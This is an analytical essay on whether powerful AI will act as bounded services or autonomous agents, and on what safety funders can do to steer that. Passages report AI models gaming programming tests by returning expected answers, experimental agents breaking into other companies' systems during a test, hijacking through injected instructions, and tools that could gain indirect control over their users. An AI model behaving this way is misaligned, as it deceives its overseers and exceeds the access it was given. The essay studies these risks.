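# How far the AI safety community can influence whether AI stays a service or becomes an agent

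## Services, agents and the choice facing safety funders

Developers can build artificial intelligence (AI) as a service or as an agent. Service AI, or tool AI, does bounded tasks on request and leaves the goals and the consequential actions to people. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts with little human direction. Many systems fall somewhere between the two. The mix matters for safety because a person who directs or approves each step has a chance to stop a mistake that an agent would carry through.

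AI safety funders and researchers usually estimate how likely powerful AI is to act mostly through agents rather than services, then fund or do research that suits the estimate. Some also fund work meant to change that likelihood, through law, company policy or different kinds of AI. How funders should divide their money between the two depends on how much the work to change the likelihood can achieve.

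### One trip, booked two ways

Suppose a traveller wants to fly to Naples. A travel search site takes the dates and lists the available flights, ranked by price or duration. The traveller picks one and pays. The site has done a bounded task, and if it got the request wrong, the traveller can see the mistake before paying.

An agent takes the same request and carries it through. In November 2026, according to The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking*, an agent from the company Booked AI found, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight on a major airline within one conversation with the customer. The customer still had to approve the particular flight and the amount before the payment went through, and Mastercard's system tied the payment to that approval. A mismatch would have stopped the payment, and any further purchase would have needed fresh consent.

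Other travel agents of this kind work similarly. Vayo, which belongs to Booking Holdings, can book every part of a trip and will use suppliers' websites by itself where it has no direct connection to them. According to TTG Italia's *Booking Holdings*, the traveller must approve each booking. Where a supplier does not accept bookings from AI agents, Vayo finds an option, checks the price and gives the traveller a payment page to complete, which is roughly what a search site does. One product can therefore switch between service and agent while planning a single holiday.

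Asking users to approve an agent's actions prevents mistakes only to the extent that users check what they approve. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) cites a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. With an approval screen, the traveller would catch that error if they read the address.

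Researchers have not agreed on where services end and agents begin. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which emphasises getting a result without help. Anthropic's definition emphasises control, with the language model directing its own process and tool use. The paper treats being an agent as a matter of degree, along five dimensions that include autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and the ability to stay consistent over time. On that approach, it is more useful to ask how much a product does alone, and toward what goals, than whether it is an agent.

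### Autonomy, capability and generality

Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the system for help. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and an observer.

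In their worked example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The request, the tools, and the model and its capability stay the same while the user's role changes. If the user is an operator, the system suggests search queries and summarises a report when asked. If the user is a consultant, the system draws up the plan, does the reading and asks for feedback, and the user may have no way to take direct control.

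Capability, meaning how well a system performs its tasks, can therefore vary independently of autonomy. A system that scores highly on tests has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Feng and colleagues also describe the reverse, a program that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching.

Generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, is also distinct from autonomy. A driverless taxi makes its own decisions in traffic but can only drive, while a chatbot may answer questions on almost any subject but act only when prompted. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give autonomy and generality separate scales. They add a third for goal complexity, which ranges from a single simple aim to goals the system generates itself, and a fourth for efficacy, which is how much a system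 can affect its surroundings. To illustrate efficacy, they contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars.

Their efficacy scale gives a reason to doubt that services are harmless. It combines the size of a system's effects with the setting in which it acts, and it places acting through people between acting in a simulation and acting in the physical world. A system with sweeping influence over what people do ranks higher than a robot that can make only small changes to its surroundings. So an AI adviser to a finance ministry could do more harm than a warehouse robot, even though the adviser never carries out any action itself.

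Feng and colleagues argue that developers can deliberately choose how much autonomy to give a system with a given set of abilities. If so, people who want less autonomous AI don't have to hold back AI progress in general. The argument seems right, though Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and few people would give a long task to a system that usually fails at it. It is also less clear how to adjust autonomy in practice. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which is about AI in regulated settings, finds no systematic account of the techniques in earlier work.

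### Karnofsky's tools and Drexler's services

The distinction entered arguments about AI safety through a dispute over a grant recommendation. People kept asking GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities for donors, to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of future AI. Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, declined to recommend the institute in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). One of his main objections was that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents. He had raised the idea in a discussion the previous year, as *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* records.

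His example was Google Maps, which considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky then reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating, from the existing data, which action would maximise some chosen quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and the alternatives to it, while an agent executes the action.

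A programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can therefore turn an agent into a tool by changing the execution instruction. Karnofsky thought that practically all software of the day could run as a tool, and that people should picture advanced AI the same way by default. He answered the objection that a tool might need to act to gather data by saying that it could propose the data collection and explain why. He added that people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked, which would already let autonomy grow gradually, one domain at a time.

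Seven years later, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a broader scheme called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He defines a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the system has translated the text, however much it knows about the world. Enough such services, including the service of developing new ones, could together cover all the tasks that people expect from a general AI. Drexler treats agents as one class of product that provides services, and he considers them optional.

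Karnofsky and Drexler distinguish agents from services differently. Karnofsky asks whether the system executes its plan or only displays it, while Drexler cares more about whether the task has an end. The Booked AI flight purchase was the work of an agent by Karnofsky's test, because the software did the buying, but an ordinary service by Drexler's, because the job ended with one ticket at one approved price. Both tests are relevant to risk. Safety researchers have worried most about systems that count as agents by both, executing their own plans in pursuit of a goal with no natural stopping point.

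Drexler acknowledged that his model partly described how developers already worked and partly advised them to continue. In 2019 he could say that the description and the advice agreed. The distinction matters to funders because advice that developers might not follow could need substantial funding, while an accurate description needs none.

### How far agents have spread by 2026

As of December 2026 agents are in wide use. OpenAI's agent Codex, which began as a tool for programmers, had more than 5 million weekly users by June, and about 20% of them were knowledge workers from outside software development, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Nearly all of OpenAI's own employees use Codex, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (2026), though the staff of an AI company are hardly typical. Anthropic found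 that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

The general public has been slower to adopt agents. EY (2026), a consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 84% had used AI, but only 16% had used AI that acts without human intervention. One in ten had let an agent buy something for them.

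People also give agents less autonomy than the agents could use. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes a study Anthropic published in February 2026, which found a gap between what its models could do alone and what users let them do. New users of its coding agent let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users granted it more freedom as they gained experience. The Codex figures suggest that the study's picture of agents as almost confined to software is already out of date, but the finding about trust matters more here. It shows that an agent's autonomy can still change after people start using it, and so far users have tended to increase it as they get used to the agent.

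The world will have AI agents, but it is still undecided how much autonomy AI systems will get, in which domains, and how open-ended their goals will be. One agent might be allowed to reorder groceries but have to ask before moving money between bank accounts, while another might be told to run a company at a profit with nobody checking its decisions. It still helps to consider two simplified futures: a services world, where most powerful AI is service-like, and an agentic world, where it mostly acts through agents.

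### Who the safety community is

The AI safety community is the researchers, funders, campaigners, policy staff and company employees who work to reduce severe risks from AI. They have no shared budget or leader. A foundation can redirect its grants but cannot order a company to keep an approval step in its product. An engineer at that company can argue for the approval step but has no vote on a law that might require it.

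Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who proposed the scales for autonomy and efficacy, also have employers with different interests. Kasirzadeh works at a university, and Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells agents. They nonetheless conclude that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system is contained, reliably aligned with human aims and significantly limited in its abilities.

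Members of the community also disagree about what helps. Karnofsky thought that the Singularity Institute was encouraging a focus on building agents and so increasing the risk it existed to reduce. If people built agents anyway in a race for power, he argued, the right response was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones, since anyone reckless enough to join such a race would be unlikely to slow down and apply the institute's theories. This was an early version of the choice funders now face between paying to make agents safe and paying to prevent their release.

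### What a funder can and cannot change

An outcome is exogenous if its probability does not depend on what the planner does, and endogenous if it partly does. The weather is exogenous to a household, which can buy umbrellas and mend the roof but cannot change the chance of rain. A house fire is endogenous because replacing old wiring makes one less likely, whereas insurance and a smoke alarm only limit the damage. A household that treated fire like the weather would buy insurance and never check the wiring. The opposite mistake is to spend money trying to change the weather.

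For AI, the probability in question is that of an agentic world. If it is exogenous, funders should forecast it as well as they can and prepare for what is coming. If it is endogenous, they can also try to move it, and four means of doing so recur in the community's work:

- Liability law can make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, which gives them a reason to limit what those systems do alone.
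- Legal limits on autonomy can reserve certain decisions for people or forbid AI to take certain actions without approval.
- Company norms are rules that AI developers adopt for themselves, such as a requirement that an agent get consent before it spends money.
- Non-agentic designs are attempts to build highly capable AI that answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals in the world.

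A safety portfolio is the division of money, staff and time among different kinds of safety work. Some work is useful mainly in an agentic world, such as research on how to monitor systems that act for days without supervision. Other work would be most useful in a services world, where the dangers Drexler lists include services that empower bad actors and services that people find addictive. Steering work, which covers the four means above, is meant to change which of these worlds we get.

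Funders and researchers have often divided their resources as if only the first two kinds of work existed. The safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the reasoning for this in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine-tenths removes only four and a half. Ngo thought superintelligent agents were much more likely to cause a catastrophe than superintelligent services. He therefore argued that technical researchers should concentrate on agents unless work on services turned out to be far more tractable, though he held this view less confidently than his others.

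The comparison assumes that somebody will eventually build such agents. Ngo's reason was that preventing it would require global coordination, which people are bad at. A funder who is less sure can also consider work that steers AI towards remaining a service, and needs to estimate how much a given sum would change the probability that such agents are built.

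## The view that markets and training methods will produce agents

Some writers think that safety funders can barely change how likely AI is to become agents. They expect buyers to pay more for agents than for tools, and developers to get more capable systems by training them to act. If these writers are right, funders should treat the spread of agents as outside their control and spend the whole safety budget on preparing for it.

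The essayist Gwern Branwen makes the fullest case for this view in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016. Gwern was replying to Karnofsky, who had expected advanced AI to run as a tool by default. Gwern argues that agents are worth more because having a person approve each step is slow and expensive, and that agents are more intelligent because they can choose their own data, computations and experiments.

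### What it costs to keep a person involved

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a whole process gains when part of it speeds up. If a person's review takes half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading. In general, if the person takes a fraction *h* of the original time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1/*h*.

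Human review therefore takes up a larger share of the time spent on a job as AI improves. Suppose a job takes ten hours, nine for the software and one for a person to check the result. Dropping the check saves 10% of the time. If the software later becomes ten times faster, the job takes an hour and 54 minutes, and dropping the check saves more than half of that. A firm that accepted the check at first might now prefer an unsupervised system, even one that makes more mistakes.

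Gwern thinks human reviewers also become less useful for catching errors, which makes the delay they cause harder to justify. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among moves suggested by several programs. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Reviewers can also lose the skill they need to spot errors, just as drivers can lose the ability to find their way after years of following satellite navigation.

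Competition adds to the pressure toward agents, because a trading firm that keeps people in its decisions loses to faster rivals. Armed forces face a similar problem. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational demands were leading those pilots to approve decisions without properly reviewing them.

The argument is strongest where speed is valuable and the reviewer adds little. It is weaker where approval takes seconds and a mistake is expensive, as with the Booked AI flight purchase, where the customer only had to confirm the flight and the price. Law can also keep people in a role after the economic case for them has weakened. Regulators still require airliners to carry pilots, though Gwern notes that human error now causes the great majority of airline accidents and doubts that pilots who oversee autopilots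 make flying safer on balance.

*The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), by Peyman Shahidi and other economists, also gives reasons to expect uneven adoption of agents that search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. Delegating saves users effort but may lead to worse decisions, so demand depends on the agent's ability and on the task. The economists expect agents to make searching and contracting easier, which supports Gwern's argument, but also to cause new problems such as congestion.

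### Why agents may be more capable

Karnofsky's proposal assumed that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent and differ only in what happened to its answer. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* disputes this, starting with a short proof. An agent can always behave like a tool by only communicating, so it does at least as well as the tool, and better where other actions help. Gwern acknowledges that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

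Most of the argument is a survey of evidence from machine learning that systems improve when they can make choices at each stage of their work. While a neural network processes an input, attention mechanisms let it focus on the relevant parts, and other designs let it decide how long to keep computing or when to consult an external memory. Automated searches can also choose a network's structure and settings, which engineers used to pick by hand.

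An algorithm can often learn from far fewer labeled examples if it chooses which ones to have labeled. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly drawn examples, the number of labels it needs to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε. If it chooses each example, it can halve the remaining interval each time, so the number grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, it needs roughly ten labels instead of roughly a thousand. This is a toy problem, and the advantage is usually smaller in practice.

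Some skills require a system to act on its surroundings while it learns. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that could only study the collection would learn little about gripping. A system can improve through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives rewards for good results and adjusts. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, first became about as good as a professional by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It then became superhuman through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself.

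Gwern accepts that systems with more choices are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but expects their advantage to grow as problems become harder and more valuable.

Much of this evidence concerns choices made inside a computer. A translation system that decides which words to attend to, and that picked its own training examples, still gives its translation to a person and stops, so it remains a service by both Karnofsky's test and Drexler's. For safety, choosing which sentence to study next is very different from moving somebody's money, even if Gwern is right that computation has no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment.

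Developers can also train a system by trial and error in a simulation and then sell it with a requirement that a person approve its actions. So the argument about intelligence is a strong reason to expect systems that can act, but a weaker reason to expect that their owners will let them act alone. That second claim has to rest on Gwern's economic argument.

### How tools could turn into agents

A tool might also become an agent without anyone intending it, as the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents*. Suppose a user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources the user controls, such as energy, money and social power. The AI is itself one of those resources and may be the most useful. For almost any goal, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might not say this openly. It could have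 that effect as a by-product, or it could lead people to consult the tool so often, and follow its advice so closely, that the tool was indirectly in control.

Some readers of the post thought a bounded request would avoid the problem, because an agent that never stops making paperclips would be a bad answer to a user who asks for only a million. Others replied that telling the tool to suggest a plan and then stop limits only the tool, and that the plan could still create an agent. They left open how far this argument applies beyond toy examples to real systems.

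Armstrong's argument also depends on somebody carrying out the plan. A user who understood the plan could refuse, so the argument is most worrying where users cannot follow the plans they approve. One reader raised the more ordinary possibility that people will keep making a tool more agent-like because "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This could happen without any hidden scheme, and it fits Anthropic's finding that people give its coding agent more freedom as they gain experience with it.

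Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the successor to the Singularity Institute), argues that developers cannot build AI that succeeds at long, difficult projects without also building AI that persistently pursues goals. Large projects keep going wrong in ways that nobody predicted, so to finish one, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target. Soares considers this persistence a form of wanting, in a behavioural sense that implies nothing about feelings.

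Soares adds that the goal may differ from the one the developers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want food, warmth and admiration, and they later invented birth control. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has a small example from AI. According to its page *Aren't AIs just tools?*, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers directly instead of writing a program to solve the problem, although neither its users nor its developers wanted that.

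Soares is probably right that long tasks require persistence. But a system can be persistent about a goal that has an end, just as a builder can work through every setback on a house and stop when it is finished. The argument implies that services will behave more like agents while they work on longer jobs. It gives less reason to expect goals with no natural stopping point, which were the main concern from combining Drexler's and Karnofsky's tests.

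Drexler argued that nobody would have a compelling practical reason to build general agents once services could do the same tasks. Critics objected that somebody would build them anyway. Someone who hoped to take over the world would have a reason to build an agent if it offered a chance of doing so. It might also be easy to build one by connecting a service that makes plans to a service that executes them and giving both access to the internet.

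Drexler hoped that responsible people would use advanced services to prepare defences before dangerous agents arrived. If the same services make agents easy to assemble, there may be little time to prepare. One reply is that an assembly of separate services would be safer than a single system trained towards a long-term goal, because people could read the plan before anything executed it. But someone in a hurry could skip that step. The objection is a convincing reason to expect that agents will exist, because it takes only one willing builder, but it is not much help in estimating how much of the world's work they would do.

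### How the prediction has fared

The best-known measure of progress towards agents comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same ones. It fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. In its simplest form, the curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*), where *H* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

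Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, sets out the longer record:

| Model | Approximate length of software task, in human time |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
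| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |

Progress has been faster than at least one well-informed forecaster expected. In January 2026, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do many of METR's hardest tasks.

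Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth in horizons less impressive, but not the growth from GPT-5 onwards.

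METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent runs unsupervised. It adds that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

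This unevenness fits Gwern's account of how capabilities develop. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where a good result may take years to recognise.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often agents completed tasks in the company's own research without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may have come from researchers changing which tasks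 they delegated.

The same report gives some support to the argument about slow reviewers. At peak times, two-thirds of researchers had four or more agents running at once, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Nobody can closely follow every step of four agents at the same time. The median researcher's use of agents would cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model.

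People nonetheless do a lot of checking. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. OpenAI said in an earlier report, from September, that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

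METR found a similar arrangement at Anthropic during an 11-week investigation. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. But the models helped mainly as research assistants to people who remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

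The main reason to doubt that agents will soon take over most work is that they are unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with company data. He calculated that agents could succeed at real tasks 80% of the time only if the tasks were no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times longer. The OpenAI figure is approximate because it includes an adjustment for vague or impossible requests, but the adjustment can't explain such a large gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work, none met its standard for employees.

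### Existence, dominance and influence

People who say that agents are inevitable may mean any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that agents will exist, that they will dominate, or that no feasible effort can change how far they dominate.

Agents already exist, and millions of people use them. Companies build them because users want them and investors are excited about them, as *If Anyone Builds It* says. Even Yoshua Bengio, a leading advocate of non-agentic AI, has moved towards an agentic design. A funder would waste money trying to prevent all agents.

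Agents are likely to dominate, though this is less certain. In software and AI research, adoption is fast and measured abilities are rising quickly. If success rates at OpenAI keep improving as they did between March and October, within a few years the company will have less reason to check each piece of work. Progress has been slower where results are hard to check, including for many of the decisions that matter most for safety, such as which laws to pass or when to use force. Agents can also do most of an organisation's work while people keep the consequential decisions, as OpenAI says they do now. Whether that counts as an agentic world depends on how much those people actually decide.

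The evidence that nobody can change the outcome is much weaker. Time horizons and success rates measure what agents can do, and adoption figures measure what people chose under the laws and company policies of 2025 and 2026. Neither is evidence of what people would choose if an unsupervised agent's mistakes cost its developer more, or if regulators required approval for certain actions. Supporting the claim would require cases in which people seriously tried to limit autonomy and it spread just as far anyway. Gwern's drone example is one such case. The Pentagon had promised to keep a person in every decision to use lethal force, but by 2019 its papers were discussing weapons whose decisions people could only audit afterwards. However, autonomy is unusually hard to limit in the military, because a country's laws don't bind its rivals.

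Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* allows that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", although "the pressure will always be there". Safety funders can work on regulation, at least, and constant pressure doesn't always determine the outcome. Companies are always under pressure to cut costs, for example, but most of them still pay for fire exits. A forecast that nothing can be done may also help bring about that result if it discourages people who would otherwise have tried.

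Funders would gain something even from a partial or temporary effect. Suppose agents eventually run most businesses whatever anyone does, but a rule keeps people in charge of large bank transfers and power grids for ten years longer than the market would have. Safety researchers would then have ten more years to make agents reliable before they controlled the systems where a failure could do the most harm.

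## The view that tool-like AI can still be chosen

Other writers think people can still keep most powerful AI systems as tools. They acknowledge that companies already sell agents and have strong reasons to sell more. But they think tools could provide most of the benefits people want from AI, and that governments can make tools the more attractive product. If they are right, safety funders should spend a good part of their money on steering AI development toward tools.

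### Drexler's case that general agents are unnecessary

Many scenarios of very rapid AI progress rely on an agent that rewrites its own code to become more intelligent, uses that intelligence to rewrite itself again, and soon surpasses its makers. Drexler agrees that AI could greatly speed up AI research, but thinks self-modifying agents have no natural role in the process.

AI research consists of many smaller tasks, such as preparing data, proposing designs, running experiments and testing the results. Developers can automate each task with a specialised system. These systems then help to produce better ones, and the cycle can approach full automation without any system modifying itself or pursuing a goal beyond its own task. Engineers already use computers to design faster ones without any computer having to redesign itself.

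Drexler expects new abilities to come from services that develop other services. If a hospital needs a system to read a rare kind of scan, one of these services can build it, so no single system has to do everything.

Gwern's argument about slow reviewers seems to apply to this scheme, since people who approved every experiment would slow the research. Drexler responds by distinguishing taking part in the research from guiding and monitoring it. People can choose its aims and inspect its results without being part of the main research cycle. He limits this answer to basic research and accepts that systems acting in the wider world raise other concerns.

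Drexler thinks that planning can also be split among separate systems, though it might seem to require an agent. His example is engineering design, where one system might propose designs while others estimate costs or look for flaws. The engineers then choose a design, and their involvement adds value because they know what the client wants.

He also expects competition to put little pressure on organisations to hand strategic decisions over to AI. Speed matters less for these decisions than for those made by the trading firms in Gwern's example. If a factory takes two years to build, a month of discussion beforehand adds only about 4% to the time, and a bad decision could do far more harm than a month's delay.

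Events since 2019 support part of this. AI has sped up AI research, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic still set its direction. However, the companies have automated much of the work with general-purpose models running as agents. One general model can do many different tasks, so the companies don't have to build a specialised system for each. Most of these tasks have an end, so they count as services by Drexler's test, but the same model could also be given a much more open-ended task.

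People often buy things they don't need because those things are convenient, so they may adopt general agents even if Drexler is right that nobody needs them. Drexler himself warns that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing for the wrong reasons. His argument is more useful for showing that the world could forgo general agents without losing too much than for predicting that it will forgo them.

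### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of powerful technology, wants governments to choose tool-like AI. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) rejects the idea that developers must build AI that is smarter than people, or that nobody can stop them. He sees the main danger in AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

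In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre considers AI systems least worrying when they have only one of three properties: autonomy, generality or high capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but can do little else. A small language model is general but neither very capable nor autonomous, and AlphaGo was superhuman but could only play Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous. Aguirre thinks managing them will take a major effort, and wants governments to prevent systems that have all three to a high degree.

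Tool AI can still cause harm. Aguirre compares it to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but which its user can control, unlike a pet tiger. He expects Tool AI to bring more convincing scams, more manipulation and large job losses over years. His answer to whether society can manage it is "a clear...maybe".

Aguirre has two requirements for a controllable system. People must stay closely involved and keep the important decisions, and any autonomy the system has must come with a guarantee, meaning a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that figure. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures, including the average time between failures. For AI, he hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, such as that a person can shut it down. However, a proof covers only what people have managed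 to define, and "stops when the operator presses this button" is much easier to define than "never harms a customer".

Aguirre argues that most of the benefits of AI don't require systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. There are already many physicists and medical researchers, and better tools would help them do more. Specialised systems are superhuman at some scientific predictions without being general. Developers can also combine components into a larger system that people can monitor.

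The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives an example of how much depends on design. AI could not yet automate a radiologist's whole job, but a company built an AI for reading medical images as an automation tool. This left the radiologist to choose between the software's best guess and her own judgment. A developer could instead build an AI that works with radiologists.

Aguirre admits that doing without more powerful AI would delay some cures, which he considers a real loss. But he thinks waiting is much safer than rushing, because people can build the more powerful systems later, once they know how to make them safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. This argument is incomplete, because people with fatal illnesses may not live to benefit, and a country that waits gains little safety if another goes ahead. It is stronger if one accepts Aguirre's view that rushing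 carries a serious risk of killing everyone or leaving people without control of their future.

Aguirre's claim about benefits has also become harder to assess. In 2025 he could say that most AI systems kept people closely involved. The coding agents of 2026 are fairly general, highly capable and able to work alone for long periods, so some of the most valuable products are now near the overlap. "Most benefits" may be too optimistic if the agents' users would lose a great deal by going back to tools, but the claim may still hold if firms could get nearly the same value from agents that stop for approval at important points.

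Aguirre objects that the word "inevitable" hides the alternatives and leaves people feeling powerless. When a company says it must build agents because its rivals will, it is describing a decision that it and its rivals are making, under rules that governments could change. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist, takes a similar view in Project Syndicate's *The World Needs a Pro-Human AI Agenda*, which warns of lost jobs, misinformation and manipulation without the promised benefits but maintains that it is not too late to change course. They are right that these are choices, but even if each company decides freely, the combined result can still be very hard to change.

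### Why risk may rise with the control a user gives up

Aguirre is most concerned about systems that combine three properties. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk rises along the whole scale of autonomy as users cede more control. They divide systems into five levels by who decides what the program does.

| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
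|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | How the program runs |
| Router | When to use each set path | How each path works |
| Tool call | How the program carries out a function | Which functions it carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing beyond the original request |

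At each higher level of autonomy, people give up another decision at which they could have stopped a mistake, and an attacker who hijacks the system can do more damage. In a hijacking, an attacker instructs an agent to hand over confidential information, then uses that information to damage the user's finances or reputation and to find more victims. A hijacked router can only choose the wrong path, while an agent that writes and runs its own code can do almost anything its computer allows.

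The paper's claim that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but it is an overall judgment based on a review of research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. The paper did not count how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. It also found exceptions, since some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level, and more autonomy brings opportunities as well as dangers for some values.

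Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* reports OpenAI's disclosure that experimental agents broke into the systems of several other companies in the summer of 2026, during what was supposed to be a controlled test. One was Hugging Face, where Mitchell and three co-authors worked when they wrote their paper. A system that could only suggest commands would have needed a person to run them.

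Mitchell and colleagues object to fully autonomous agents, meaning systems that can write and execute code beyond limits set in advance, but they think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. Codex and similar products already write and run code, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how well their restrictions hold. If risk does rise gradually with autonomy, funders can do some good by persuading a company to keep one more decision with its users, even if the product remains an agent.

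### What the Pro-Human AI Declaration asks for

A broad political coalition now supports ideas like these. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for controllable AI tools that increase what people can do, instead of a "race to replace" them. Hardin (2026) reports in *Statement of shared principles on AI* that the coalition wrote the declaration over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it.

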